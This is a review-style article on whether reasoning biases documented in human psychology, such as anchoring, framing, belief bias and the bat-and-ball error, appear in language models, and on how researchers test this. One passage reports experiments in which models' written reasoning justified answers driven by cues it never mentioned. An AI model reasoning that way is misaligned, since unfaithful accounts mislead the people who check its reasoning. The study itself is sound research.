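# Whether reasoning failures documented in human psychology appear in language models

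## Reasoning failures in people and how they are tested in language models

Cognitive biases are systematic errors in human judgment and choice. Psychologists have documented them since the 1960s, often by giving people short written problems and comparing their answers with what logic or probability theory requires. Because the problems are written, researchers can give them almost unchanged to a language model, a program that learns from a huge body of text and produces text in reply. Many now do this to find out whether systems that learned from human writing make the same mistakes as people. They also use a smaller set of psychology tasks on which people do worse when they deliberate.

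### Biases, and losses from thinking

A cognitive bias is a systematic shift in judgment or choice caused by something that should not matter, or a systematic departure from a stated norm. It pushes many people's answers in the same direction, so errors scattered in all directions do not count as one.

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they saw beforehand. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune for participants and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. They then asked participants to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among participants who saw a 10 and 45% among those who saw a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

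A framing effect is a change in preference caused by a change in wording. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. When the first programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Other students read that 400 people would die under the first programme, which is the same outcome, and only 22% chose it.

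Deliberation can also make people less accurate. In the best-known case, people watched a video of a bank robbery, and those who then described the robber in words were 25% worse at picking the robber from a line-up than those who listed US states and capitals. Psychologists use the term verbal overshadowing for this effect, in which describing something, such as a face, can make it harder to recognise later. *Registered Replication Report* (Alogna, Attaya and colleagues, 2014) describes two large sets of replications, which found drops of 4% and 16%, depending on when people gave the description. Some experiments also found that being told to look for rules made people worse at implicit statistical learning, which means learning regularities from examples without being able to state them. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, trace many of these losses to tasks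 that depend on information that words encode poorly.

### What makes an answer wrong

Researchers judge whether an answer is a failure by comparing it with the normative answer, which is the correct answer under logic, probability theory or another stated standard.

People tend to accept an invalid argument when they already believe its conclusion, an error known as belief bias. An example is the argument that all mammals breathe air, whales breathe air, and therefore whales are mammals. The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises, since lizards also breathe air and are not mammals.

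To study how people judge probability, Tversky and Kahneman gave participants personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and asked how likely each sketch was to describe an engineer. Some participants were told that the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others that it had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the odds after reading a sketch equal the odds before reading it multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the sketch. Everyone read the same sketches, so the odds that a sketch described an engineer should have been (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.44, times as high in the condition with more engineers. Participants in the two conditions gave essentially the same probabilities. Even for a sketch written to contain no information about the man's profession, participants in both conditions gave a probability of 50%.

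Many bias tests instead assume that an answer should stay the same when a change to the question adds no relevant information. This norm can be applied without knowing the right answer. In the disease problem, either programme is defensible, but switching between them when only the wording has changed is an error. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) applies the same idea to models. It defines the normative response to framing as a choice that does not vary with the wording, and to anchoring as an estimate that ignores the anchor or adjusts properly away from it. Psychologists still argue over whether the textbook answers to some of the classic problems are the normative ones.

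### Dual-process theory

The usual explanation of cognitive biases is dual-process theory, the view that human judgment combines fast, intuitive processing with slow, deliberate processing that can correct it. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) defends a version in which Type 1 processes automatically supply a default answer, which Type 2 processes may or may not replace. Type 2 processing lets people reason about hypothetical situations and draws heavily on working memory, the small store that holds what they are currently thinking about. Popular accounts call the two types System 1 and System 2.

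De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, illustrates dual-process theory with two trays of marbles. The small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and the large tray holds 100, nine of them red. Drawing a red marble wins a prize. The small tray offers a 10% chance of winning and the large tray 9%, yet people often pick the large tray. According to the theory, seeing nine red marbles rather than one triggers a quick answer, the large tray, and most people stop there. Those who work out the proportions can override that answer.

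The simple form of dual-process theory predicts that, on problems where a tempting answer conflicts with the normative one, people should make fewer errors when they deliberate more and more errors under time pressure. Early experiments tended to support this. De Neys reviews later experiments, including large replications, that found small effects or none, and argues that there is no solid ground for assuming that intuition cannot produce the correct answer. Evans and Stanovich defend the theory but also reject the idea that intuition is always to blame for bias and that deliberation always gives the correct response. Thinking in words can even make performance worse, as in verbal overshadowing. So if a model's biases persisted after long reasoning, that would be evidence against the simple form of the theory as applied to models, but it would not by itself show that the model differs from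 people.

### How a language model produces an answer

Developers first train a language model on a very large amount of text to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. A model with only this training is called a base model. It continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper.

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. Developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses, and they often use people's ratings of its answers as a reward signal, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) think human biases probably enter models through both pretraining and post-training, since people produced the pretraining text and also supply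 the instructions and feedback.

To answer a prompt, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. In a process called sampling, the software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens are picked, and at any temperature above zero the same question can produce different answers on different runs. A model can also pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. This does not change the model's parameters, the internal numbers set during training.

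With direct answering, the model answers without first writing any reasoning. With chain of thought, it writes intermediate reasoning before its answer. The answer can depend on that reasoning because each token, or unit of text, that the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. Users at first asked for this with phrases such as "think step by step". A reasoning model is one that developers have trained to produce extended reasoning before it answers. Researchers count its reasoning tokens, the ones it writes before answering, as a measure of deliberation.

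Experimenters can hurry people but cannot stop them from deliberating entirely, whereas many models can be told to answer without reasoning first. However, Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, found that DeepSeek-R1 and the thinking version of Qwen3 kept reasoning even at a requested budget of zero tokens. Model reasoning also resembles human deliberation only loosely. Evans and Stanovich define Type 2 processing partly by its load on working memory, and Liu and colleagues point out that a model can use far more text at once than a person can hold in memory.

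### The basic experiment

Most bias tests use a vignette, a short written scenario followed by a question. Researchers write a control version and a treatment version that differ only in the feature whose influence they want to test. The following made-up pair uses the pattern of the anchoring test by Malberg and colleagues.

> Control version: You manage a regional library service and must decide how much of next year's purchasing budget to spend on audiobooks. Which share do you choose? (Options: 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%.)

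> Treatment version: You manage a regional library service and must decide how much of next year's purchasing budget to spend on audiobooks. Do you intend to spend more than 80%? Which share do you choose? (Same options.)

The experimenter puts each version to the model in a separate conversation, repeats this, say, twenty times, and averages the answers. Suppose the model's answers average 30% in the control version and 45% in the treatment version. There is no correct share of audiobooks, so neither average is wrong by itself. The error is the 15-point gap between them. Without the control version, an answer of 45% might mean only that the model favours audiobooks, so *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) never measures bias from one condition alone. Large test batteries convert such gaps into a score between −1 and 1.

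The 80% mentioned in the question may not be irrelevant. A spin of a wheel carries no information about the United Nations, but the 80% could be a hint from somebody who knows the library trade, and moving towards it would then be reasonable. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) addresses this problem by presenting identical numbers both as the output of a random generator, where a pull towards the number is clearly an error, and as a figure from a reliable source, where it may be reasonable.

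An item is one distinct test question or scenario, so forty runs of the library vignette still count as one item. More runs measure more precisely how the model answers that vignette, but not how it would answer another. Kraishan made 12,350 calls to seven models using 30 items, five for each of six biases, and therefore treats each bias as having five independent observations.

Inventing new vignettes also guards against contamination, the presence of a test, its answer or discussion of it in a model's training data. The disease problem is in many textbooks, so a model's training data may include it alongside an explanation of the error it is designed to elicit. But new vignettes raise doubts about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its designers say it measures. A shift in a model's answer about an imaginary library budget may not be the same phenomenon that Tversky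 and Kahneman produced with their wheel.

### Four possible results

If the treatment average is 45%, as above, the model has shifted in the human direction, meaning the way the treatment version shifts people's answers. Kraishan found this for anchoring, with an effect size (Cohen's d) of 1.89, which is very large by psychologists' conventions.

If the treatment average stays at 30%, there is no shift. Kraishan found no shift for availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A null result can mean that the irrelevant feature does not affect the model, or that the test was not sensitive enough to detect an effect, for instance because the model's control answer was already at the end of the scale.

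The treatment average might instead fall to 15%. A reliable shift opposite to the human direction is a reversed bias, and Kraishan found one for framing. A model whose estimate moves away from an irrelevant number still depends on that number, so a reversal is not evidence of resistance to the bias or of an improvement on people. Reversals can also make an average over several biases misleading. In Kraishan's data, the overall mean was negative for every model, although anchoring was strongly positive.

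Finally, the model may make errors of a kind people do not make. The survey *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) lists an experiment by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues in which models answered problems from cognitive psychology irrationally, but in different ways from people. Huang and colleagues found a possible example. Their three models picked the first-listed answer to opinion questions 77% to 79% of the time, against a chance rate of about 37%. They attribute this kind of bias to the way developers train models, but it may not be unique to models, because the order of options also sways human survey respondents. The paired design can miss such an error. A model that always chose the first option would answer 0% to both versions of the library vignette and appear unbiased, so experimenters also have to shuffle the options.

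### Does the cause match?

If a model's answers shift in the same direction as people's, the model behaves like people on that test. A pair of averages cannot show whether it does so for the same reason.

Research on anchoring in people shows how an explanation for a reasoning failure can be tested. Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start from a number and adjust too little. They then tested this explanation on a task that supplied no starting number. High-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, and those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. If students multiply the first few numbers and adjust too little from there, both groups should estimate too low, and the ascending group should estimate lower,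 which is what happened.

A model whose answer drifts towards 80% in the library vignette may do so for different reasons than people do. It may have learned from its training text that the number in a question tends to be near the number in the answer, or post-training may have taught it to treat whatever a user mentions as a hint. Either habit would produce the same 15-point shift. Reading the chain of thought is not a reliable way to tell these explanations apart, because Kraishan cites experiments in which models' written reasoning justified answers that depended on cues the reasoning never mentioned.

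Kraishan varied how much the models reasoned, on the argument that a bias with a dual-process cause should shrink as reasoning tokens increase. Huang and colleagues studied the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt. They trained simple classifiers to tell prompts that encouraged a bias from prompts that discouraged it. They then altered the activations along the direction that separated the two kinds of prompt, which cut biased responses by 26% to 32%. This result is evidence about what causes biased responses in the models, but it doesn't show whether biases in people have a similar cause.

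Liu and colleagues started from the cause of a reasoning failure in people and asked whether a model could share it. They expected models that reason in language to fail where people fail because the material is hard to describe in words, as with faces. They saw much less reason to expect models to fail where people do because they cannot keep enough details in mind at once.

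## Theoretical reasons to expect shared or different failures

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so we might expect them to make the same reasoning mistakes. But psychologists often attribute those mistakes to limits of time, memory and attention that models do not share. Several arguments start from one of these two facts, and each leads to predictions that experiments could disprove.

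### Copying from human text

The simplest argument for shared failures is that models learn them from human writing. Huang and colleagues observe that cognitive biases pervade this writing, so a model that learns its statistical patterns may also pick up the reasoning shortcuts. Training on next-word prediction rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, whether or not it was sound.

Some biases are easier to learn from text than others. Belief bias appears directly in text, because people often write down bad arguments for conclusions they like. A framing effect is harder to learn because it is a difference between two groups of people who each saw a different wording of the same problem, and no single document has to contain it. A model would have to learn that talk of lives saved tends to be followed by cautious choices, and talk of deaths by gambles.

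If language models get these biases mainly from their training text, base models should already show them, and in the same direction as humans. A bias that was reversed, or that appeared only after post-training, would be evidence against this explanation. Experiments that compare training stages can test it. For example, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) separates the effects of pretraining, finetuning data and chance variation in training.

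Language models are also trained on published psychology experiments about human error, and a model might imitate the behaviour these experiments report even where the report calls it a mistake. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested this with loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. They offered GPT-4o and a Qwen model a series of coin tosses that either won $6 or lost a set amount between $2 and $10. They then calculated a loss-aversion coefficient from the point at which a model began to refuse. A model that accepted a $4 loss but refused a $5 loss scored the average of 6/4 and 6/5, or 1.35. A score of 1 meant equal weight for gains and losses.

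GPT-4o's loss aversion averaged 1.09 with no paper in the prompt. It averaged 1.79 when the prompt included the abstract of a meta-analysis that put the human average at 1.96, and 1.04 when the abstract reported almost no loss aversion. Qwen shifted in the same direction, but much less. In another experiment, the prompt described invented participants who were either loss-averse or the opposite, and the models shifted towards the behaviour described. The size of the invented study, 43 or 10,583 participants, made almost no difference.

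The imitation could be quite shallow. Yechiam and Tarabeih told the models that two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, had equal value and that people had preferred 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. That choice doesn't show that people prefer Tenits as a currency, since 28 Tenits are worth more than 26 Tanas. The models still favoured Tenits in their own choices.

These results are weaker evidence about the effects of training than they seem. The prompt with the abstracts told the models to answer using only the information provided, so the models may have shifted partly because they were following that instruction. The papers were also in the prompt, so this is a case of in-context learning. The condition with no paper comes closer to testing what the models learned in training. In that condition, GPT-4o was barely loss-averse and Qwen leaned slightly towards gain seeking. Loss aversion is one of the best-known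 findings in behavioural economics, so both models' training data very probably included it, but this had not made either model strongly loss-averse.

If models acquire biases by imitating their training text, the biases should be strongest on famous effects and recognisable tests. Equally strong biases on new vignettes, or on effects that nobody had published when the model was trained, would count against this explanation. Texts that describe a bias usually give the normative answer too, and the imitation argument does not explain why a model should reproduce the participants' errors instead.

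### What language encodes badly

A third reason to expect shared failures applies to tasks on which people do worse when they think in words. Liu and colleagues argue that language readily expresses relationships such as logical entailment and simple, broad patterns, but is much less suited to fine perceptual detail, complex grammars and patterns with arbitrary exceptions. "A middle-aged man with short brown hair and a narrow nose" fits thousands of faces, so anyone who relies on that description loses the details that distinguished the face they saw. A model that writes out its reasoning about a picture produces the same kind of description before it answers, and may lose the same details.

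If the limits of language cause the failure, a model should recognise faces less accurately with chain of thought than when answering directly, but should not lose accuracy on material that is easy to put into words. People show this pattern, since verbal overshadowing does not extend to recognising a spoken statement or solving logical problems. If chain of thought harmed models just as much on spoken statements, something other than the limits of language would have to be the cause. Evidence that models recognise faces better after describing them would also count against this explanation.

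### Scarce time, memory and computation

The main argument for different failures is that AI systems can escape constraints that shape human thought. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, derives many features of human thought from three such constraints: limited time to learn, a single brain with fixed computing capacity, and no way to copy the contents of one brain into another. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from over 400 billion tokens, which Griffiths compares to more than 5,000 years of continuous speech. Griffiths concludes that systems without these constraints may lack traits that people associate with human intelligence.

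Resource-rational analysis extends this reasoning to errors. It treats human thinking as the best use of limited resources, so that some biases are the price of sensible economies. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best mental shortcut, or heuristic, h* for a situation as the one with the highest expected value after subtracting the cost of thinking:

h* = argmax over h of { E[u(result)] − E[cost] }

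Here u(result) is the value of the judgment or decision that the heuristic h produces, and the cost is the value of whatever else the person could have done with the same time and mental effort. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution and learning have already found good shortcuts for most decisions, so people do not have to solve this equation themselves.

On this view, anchoring is a trade-off between speed and accuracy. A person starts from the anchor and repeatedly considers small changes. According to *Pause before action*, a change in the model is more likely when the new value is more probable and the current value is less probable. After enough steps, the starting point would stop mattering, but each step takes time.

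The library vignette can show how the effort of adjusting affects the answer, using a simplified rule in which each adjustment closes a fifth of the remaining gap. Suppose the manager would choose 30% if thinking took no effort, but starts from the 80% in the question, 50 points away. Each point of error carries a penalty of one unit, and each adjustment carries a penalty of three. The first adjustment closes 10 points, so it is worth making. After six, the gap is about 13 points and a seventh would close only 2.6, so the manager should stop at about 43%. If the penalty for each adjustment were only 0.1 units, the manager should make 21 of them and finish at about 30.5%.

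Anchoring should therefore shrink as thinking takes less time or effort. A model that can produce thousands of reasoning tokens in a short time should anchor less than a busy person, and less still as its token budget grows. Similar predictions follow for other biases. Lieder and Griffiths describe analyses in which it is often better to consider only the one to three most relevant variables, and a related model predicts base-rate neglect, the error in the problem about engineers and lawyers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives a similar explanation for habits, which replace demanding planning when time is short.

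It is still unclear how well this theory explains people's reasoning. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* cites an experiment in which participants with depleted mental resources adjusted less from an anchor, as the theory would suggest. In its own study, waking people at night made them groggy, but the grogginess did not strengthen anchoring. Lieder and Griffiths themselves write that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. They present the approach as a method in which researchers revise their assumptions about people's limits when a prediction fails. This makes the approach useful for modeling the mind but hard to refute.

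Models also have limits of their own. In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) survey experiments in which models failed when a task demanded too much working memory. Models suffered far more than people from proactive interference, in which older information disrupts the recall of newer updates. A model that can take in a long text evidently cannot always use all of it. Song and colleagues trace another problem, sensitivity to the order of information, to causal masking, which lets each token draw only on the tokens before it. Causal masking can produce this sensitivity regardless of the training data. People show order effects too, so the same failure could have different causes in people and models. If changing only the training data removed the effect in models, that would be evidence against causal masking as the cause.

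The arguments from scarcity and inheritance can both be right about where a bias comes from. A person may anchor because thinking takes effort, and then write the anchored number down. A model trained on many such numbers could learn the pattern without needing to save effort itself. So if a model anchored just as strongly however long it reasoned, that would undermine the prediction that removing the human constraint removes the human error, but not the explanation of anchoring in people.

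### Errors that follow the probability of text

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, recommend studying a language model by first considering the task that shaped it. Biologists similarly expect a bird that buries thousands of seeds to have good spatial memory, because it has to find them again. A language model's main training task was to predict the next word of internet text, so McCoy and colleagues predict that models will be more accurate when the correct answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability should be irrelevant.

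One of their examples is rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. The decoding method is the same whether or not the message makes sense. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words. When the answer should have been "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users", GPT-4 produced a sentence about Annabeth and Prophetic Users.

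Bayes' rule explains why this might happen. Finding the most probable output for a given input amounts to maximising

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first term measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how common the candidate is as text. If a model had learned the cipher perfectly, the first term would be zero for every wrong answer, so the second could not affect the result. If it has learned the cipher imperfectly, the first term is above zero for some wrong answers, and the second can matter. Suppose the correct decoding gets 0.6 on the first term and a wrong one gets 0.1, but the wrong one is 20 times as common in text. Their products are then in the ratio 0.6 to 2, so the wrong answer scores higher. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that a model actually does this calculation, only that it should behave as if it did.

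People who can decode one rot-13 message can presumably decode another, so tests designed for people would probably miss this failure. Similarly, the models counted to 100 more accurately than to many smaller but rarer numbers, such as 59. This effect of frequency can also produce errors that look human, if the mistaken answer to a question is more common in text than the correct one.

The account would be wrong if a model made many errors and they were unrelated to how probable the right answer was. A model that makes no errors cannot be used to test it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, on some of the tasks. Its accuracy on the cipher still rose from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Rare versions of tasks, such as sorting words into reverse alphabetical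 order, no longer seemed harder than common ones. But reverse sorting was harder than ordinary sorting when McCoy and colleagues made the lists more difficult by starting every word with the same letter. Training for reasoning had therefore weakened these effects but not removed them, at least in this 2024 model.

### Training towards correct answers

*Embers of Autoregression* leaves post-training out of its analysis because next-word prediction makes up far more of training. But post-training could weaken or strengthen biases. When developers reward a model for correct answers to problems in logic or probability, they directly penalise belief bias and base-rate neglect. Rewarding answers that people like may strengthen biases because, as Song and colleagues point out, the raters are biased themselves.

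Many vignettes, including the one about the audiobook budget, have no correct answer to reward. Post-training can affect responses to them only by generalizing from other problems, and the effect may overshoot. A model that has learned to discount suggestive numbers might move its answer away from the 80% in the question instead of ignoring it. It might also reject the obvious answer to a problem when that answer is right, as if it were a trick question. Overshooting would produce reversed biases, which inheritance does not predict.

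A reversed bias alone does not show that post-training overshot, though. Qwen's slight gain seeking might come from post-training, but it could also have been present in the base model, which Yechiam and Tarabeih did not test. If a reversal were equally strong in the base model, overshooting could not explain that bias. If rewarding correct answers left errors unchanged even on problems with a checkable answer, there would be little reason to expect it to change anything else.

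### When a human failure should carry over

Liu and colleagues predicted whether a model would share a human failure by asking what psychology has found about people and whether the constraint behind the finding also applies to the model. They therefore expected failures caused by the limits of language to carry over to models, but not those caused by a small working memory. They considered six tasks on which people do worse when they think in words, and saw clear grounds to expect the same of models on only three.

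Applying the condition requires knowing why people fail, which is often disputed, as it is for anchoring. It also requires an accurate view of what limits models, and the findings on proactive interference suggest that memory does limit them in some ways. Researchers have to name the constraint before they see the result, or they could explain any outcome by deciding afterwards whether the constraint applied.

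Even a correct prediction can have another explanation. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that adapting the human tasks for models may itself have removed the effect. The clearest evidence against the condition would be a model that reliably failed as people do on a task where the human constraint was plainly missing. A model could fail this way through inheritance or imitation, since it can copy an error without sharing its cause.

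## Classic puzzles, in their published form and reworded

Early tests of language models mostly used puzzles copied from psychology papers. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave twelve published vignettes to the largest version of GPT-3. They sorted its answers into correct ones, mistakes that people commonly make, and anything else.

One vignette was Tversky and Kahneman's Linda problem. Readers learn that Linda is outspoken, bright and politically active, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also an active feminist. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option cannot be more likely. Many people choose it anyway, an error known as the conjunction fallacy, and GPT-3 chose it too.

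GPT-3 did better than most people on the Wason selection task. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the task is to choose which to turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, since an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people turn over A and 4, although nothing behind the 4 could break it.

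GPT-3 gave six correct answers and six common mistakes, and Binz and Schulz classed all twelve as human-like. This is a weak test of whether GPT-3 resembles people, because GPT-3 could fail only by giving an answer that few people would give.

GPT-3 made mistakes when Binz and Schulz altered the classic puzzles. When they listed the cards in the Wason selection task as 4, 7, A and K, it chose to turn over A and K. In a problem where 85% of a city's cabs were green and the other 15% were blue, it put the probability that a cab in an accident was black at 20%. Binz and Schulz concluded that their twelve vignettes could not show that GPT-3 would pass as a person in a psychology experiment, partly because the vignettes had probably appeared in its training data.

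### The bat and the ball

The cognitive reflection test consists of short problems with a tempting wrong answer. The best known says that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Most people think of 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs x, the bat costs x + 1.00, so

x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10

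2x = 0.10

x = 0.05

The ball costs 5 cents. Dual-process theory treats 10 cents as the intuitive answer, which deliberation can correct.

GPT-3 gave the intuitive answer to all three of the original problems. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski wanted more items, and ones the models had not already seen, so they created 50 new versions of each problem. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (2023) reports how ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, and 455 people answered them. An earlier version of the paper, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), lists some of the new problems. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera costs 20 cents, but the tempting answer is 40 cents.

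The smallest models mostly gave answers that made little sense. The tempting answer became more common as the models grew, rising from under 5% of responses in the early models to 21% in a mid-sized GPT-3 and 70% to 90% in the largest GPT-3 models. People gave it 55% of the time. The tempting answer then largely disappeared in the ChatGPT models.

| Who answered | Correct | Tempting answer | Other |
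|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003), told to use algebra | 28% | 29% | 43% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| ChatGPT-4, told not to explain its reasoning | 88% | 10% | 2% |

Chain of thought can explain only a small part of the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT on these problems. ChatGPT usually wrote out its reasoning without being asked. To test whether this made it more accurate, Hagendorff and colleagues told the models to give the shortest possible answer and no explanation. The models stopped writing out their reasoning completely, but ChatGPT-4 still solved 88% of the problems, and the accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5 did not reliably change.

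ChatGPT's training data may instead have included many similar problems. Hagendorff and colleagues found that examples alone could produce a similar improvement. GPT-3 solved none of the bat-and-ball problems without examples, but 78% of them when the prompt contained 30 solved ones. Two solved examples raised its accuracy from 2% to 92% on another type of problem, such as working out how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes.

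However, a model can learn to solve these problems without learning to resist tempting answers in general. In every bat-and-ball problem, the correct answer is half the tempting one, and in every widget problem, it is a duration given in the question. The 150 problems therefore amount to closer to three independent tests than 150.

The 50 semantic illusions in the same study are more varied. These are questions with a false assumption built in, such as how many animals of each kind Moses, rather than Noah, took on the Ark. GPT-3 missed the error in 72% of them, while ChatGPT-3.5 spotted it in 74% and ChatGPT-4 in 88%. No single formula solves them all, so they are better evidence of a general improvement.

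*Do Large Language Models reason like us?* reports the same progression across successive OpenAI models on new versions of the reflection and Linda problems. But the problems that people found hardest were not necessarily the hardest for the models. A retest of ChatGPT and GPT-4 a few months later produced different scores, some of them worse.

### Believable conclusions

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) also wrote new problems for *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, and gave the same problems to people and five models from Google and OpenAI. They varied whether a problem's content agreed with what people believe while keeping its logical form fixed.

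Their main test of belief bias used syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion. People often accept the invalid argument that all students read, some people who read write essays, and therefore some students write essays. They are much less likely to accept it when "write essays" becomes "are professors", although the logic is the same.

Like people, all five models judged syllogisms more accurately when valid conclusions were believable and invalid ones were not. People and models tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable, whether or not it followed from the premises. When the conclusion was unbelievable, the judgments of people and three of the models depended more on whether it followed. The syllogisms that people got wrong more often also tended to be harder for the models.

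The models matched people less closely on the Wason task. People find it easier when the rule is familiar, for example that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. In this study, only the slowest 15% of participants beat chance on realistic rules, and no group did so reliably on arbitrary ones. Three models did significantly better on realistic rules, and the other two showed a weaker tendency in the same direction. But the models less often made people's typical mistake of picking the two cards that the rule mentions, and more often picked a card to which the rule did not apply. Some of this difference depended on how Lampinen and colleagues scored the models' answers.

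Lampinen and colleagues suggest two sources for the models' belief bias. The models may have copied bad arguments from human writing, or they may have learned that most text is believable and so favor believable conclusions. The second explanation does not require human errors in the training data, and it fits McCoy and colleagues' finding that models do better when the right answer is probable text.

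Later models differ more from people on the Wason task. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian. All three models were significantly more accurate than the human control group in every language, except ChatGPT in Russian.

### Mistakes that people rarely make

*(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) found that most wrong answers from the seven models it tested did not resemble human bias. Each model was given nine classic problems and three easier versions, ten times each. GPT-3.5 made typical human mistakes most often, in 22% of its responses, but another 44% were wrong in some other way. GPT-4 reached the right answer by sound reasoning in 69% of its responses and showed the human bias in only 4%.

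In some of the other errors, a model's answer contradicted its own reasoning. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may switch to the remaining door. Switching wins two times in three. A small Llama 2 model wrote that staying would lose and switching would win, and then concluded that the choice made no difference. In a version of the Wason task, Google's Bard correctly worked out that two letters needed checking, but then named only one.

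These results seem to conflict with those of Hagendorff and colleagues, who found that the largest GPT-3 models usually made the same mistake people tend to make. The difference may be due to how much working the answers contained. A bat-and-ball problem has one obvious wrong answer, and GPT-3 gave it in a few words. When Hagendorff and colleagues told GPT-3 to use algebra, it gave that answer less often but made other errors almost three times as often. A model that writes several steps has more chances to make errors other than the typical human one.

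Results on the easier versions weakly suggest contamination, meaning that the models had seen the classic puzzles in training. The easier versions explain the situation more fully, and people do better on them. The models generally did no better on them, except on a problem about the reliability of an AIDS test. GPT-4 named the Monty Hall problem in nine of ten responses to the classic version, but never in response to the easier one.

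### What a reworded puzzle can show

If a model has seen a puzzle and its solution, it may simply be recalling the correct answer. A human-like mistake may also be recall, because the same texts contain the well-known wrong answer. Researchers therefore change the puzzle in ways that should not matter to someone who understands it, or in ways that should change the answer. Here are four made-up changes to the bat-and-ball problem.

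| Change | Reworded problem | Correct answer | Answer that suggests recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| New numbers | The total is $1.30 and the bat costs $1.00 more | 15 cents | 5 cents |
| New names | A lamp and a bulb, at the original prices | 5 cents | 10 cents, from a model that solves the original |
| New story, same logical form | Two films last 110 minutes in total and one is 100 minutes longer. How long is the shorter film? | 5 minutes | 10 minutes, from a model that solves the original |
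| Trap removed | The two cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1.00 | 10 cents | 5 cents |

A model that solves every version of a puzzle has learned more than a single answer, though it may have learned only a formula for that kind of problem. If it solves the original but makes the human mistake when the names are changed, it solved the original by recalling the answer. If it makes the human mistake in every version, it probably did not copy that mistake from discussions of the original. When the puzzle is changed so that the obvious answer is correct, a model can make the opposite error by recognising the puzzle and giving the clever answer to the original.

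In a similar test, Binz and Schulz told GPT-3 that the bat cost $1.00 more than the bat, which is impossible, and it still answered that the ball cost 10 cents.

A model's accuracy can drop on a reworded puzzle even if it had not memorised the answer to the published one, because a new story can make a problem harder for people and models alike. People find the Wason task easier when the rule concerns drinking ages, for example, although they have not memorised the answer. The test therefore needs many pairs of problems and preferably human answers to both versions.

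### Swapping words in hundreds of problems

Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, ran rewording tests on a large scale. They define token bias as a predictable shift in a model's answers when the words of a problem change but its logic does not. For each pair of problems they noted whether the model solved both, neither, or only one. If the wording is irrelevant, a model should fail the original alone about as often as it fails the altered version alone. With a and b as the numbers of these two kinds of mismatch, they calculated

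z = (a − b) / √(a + b)

Values beyond about 2 in either direction are unlikely to arise by chance.

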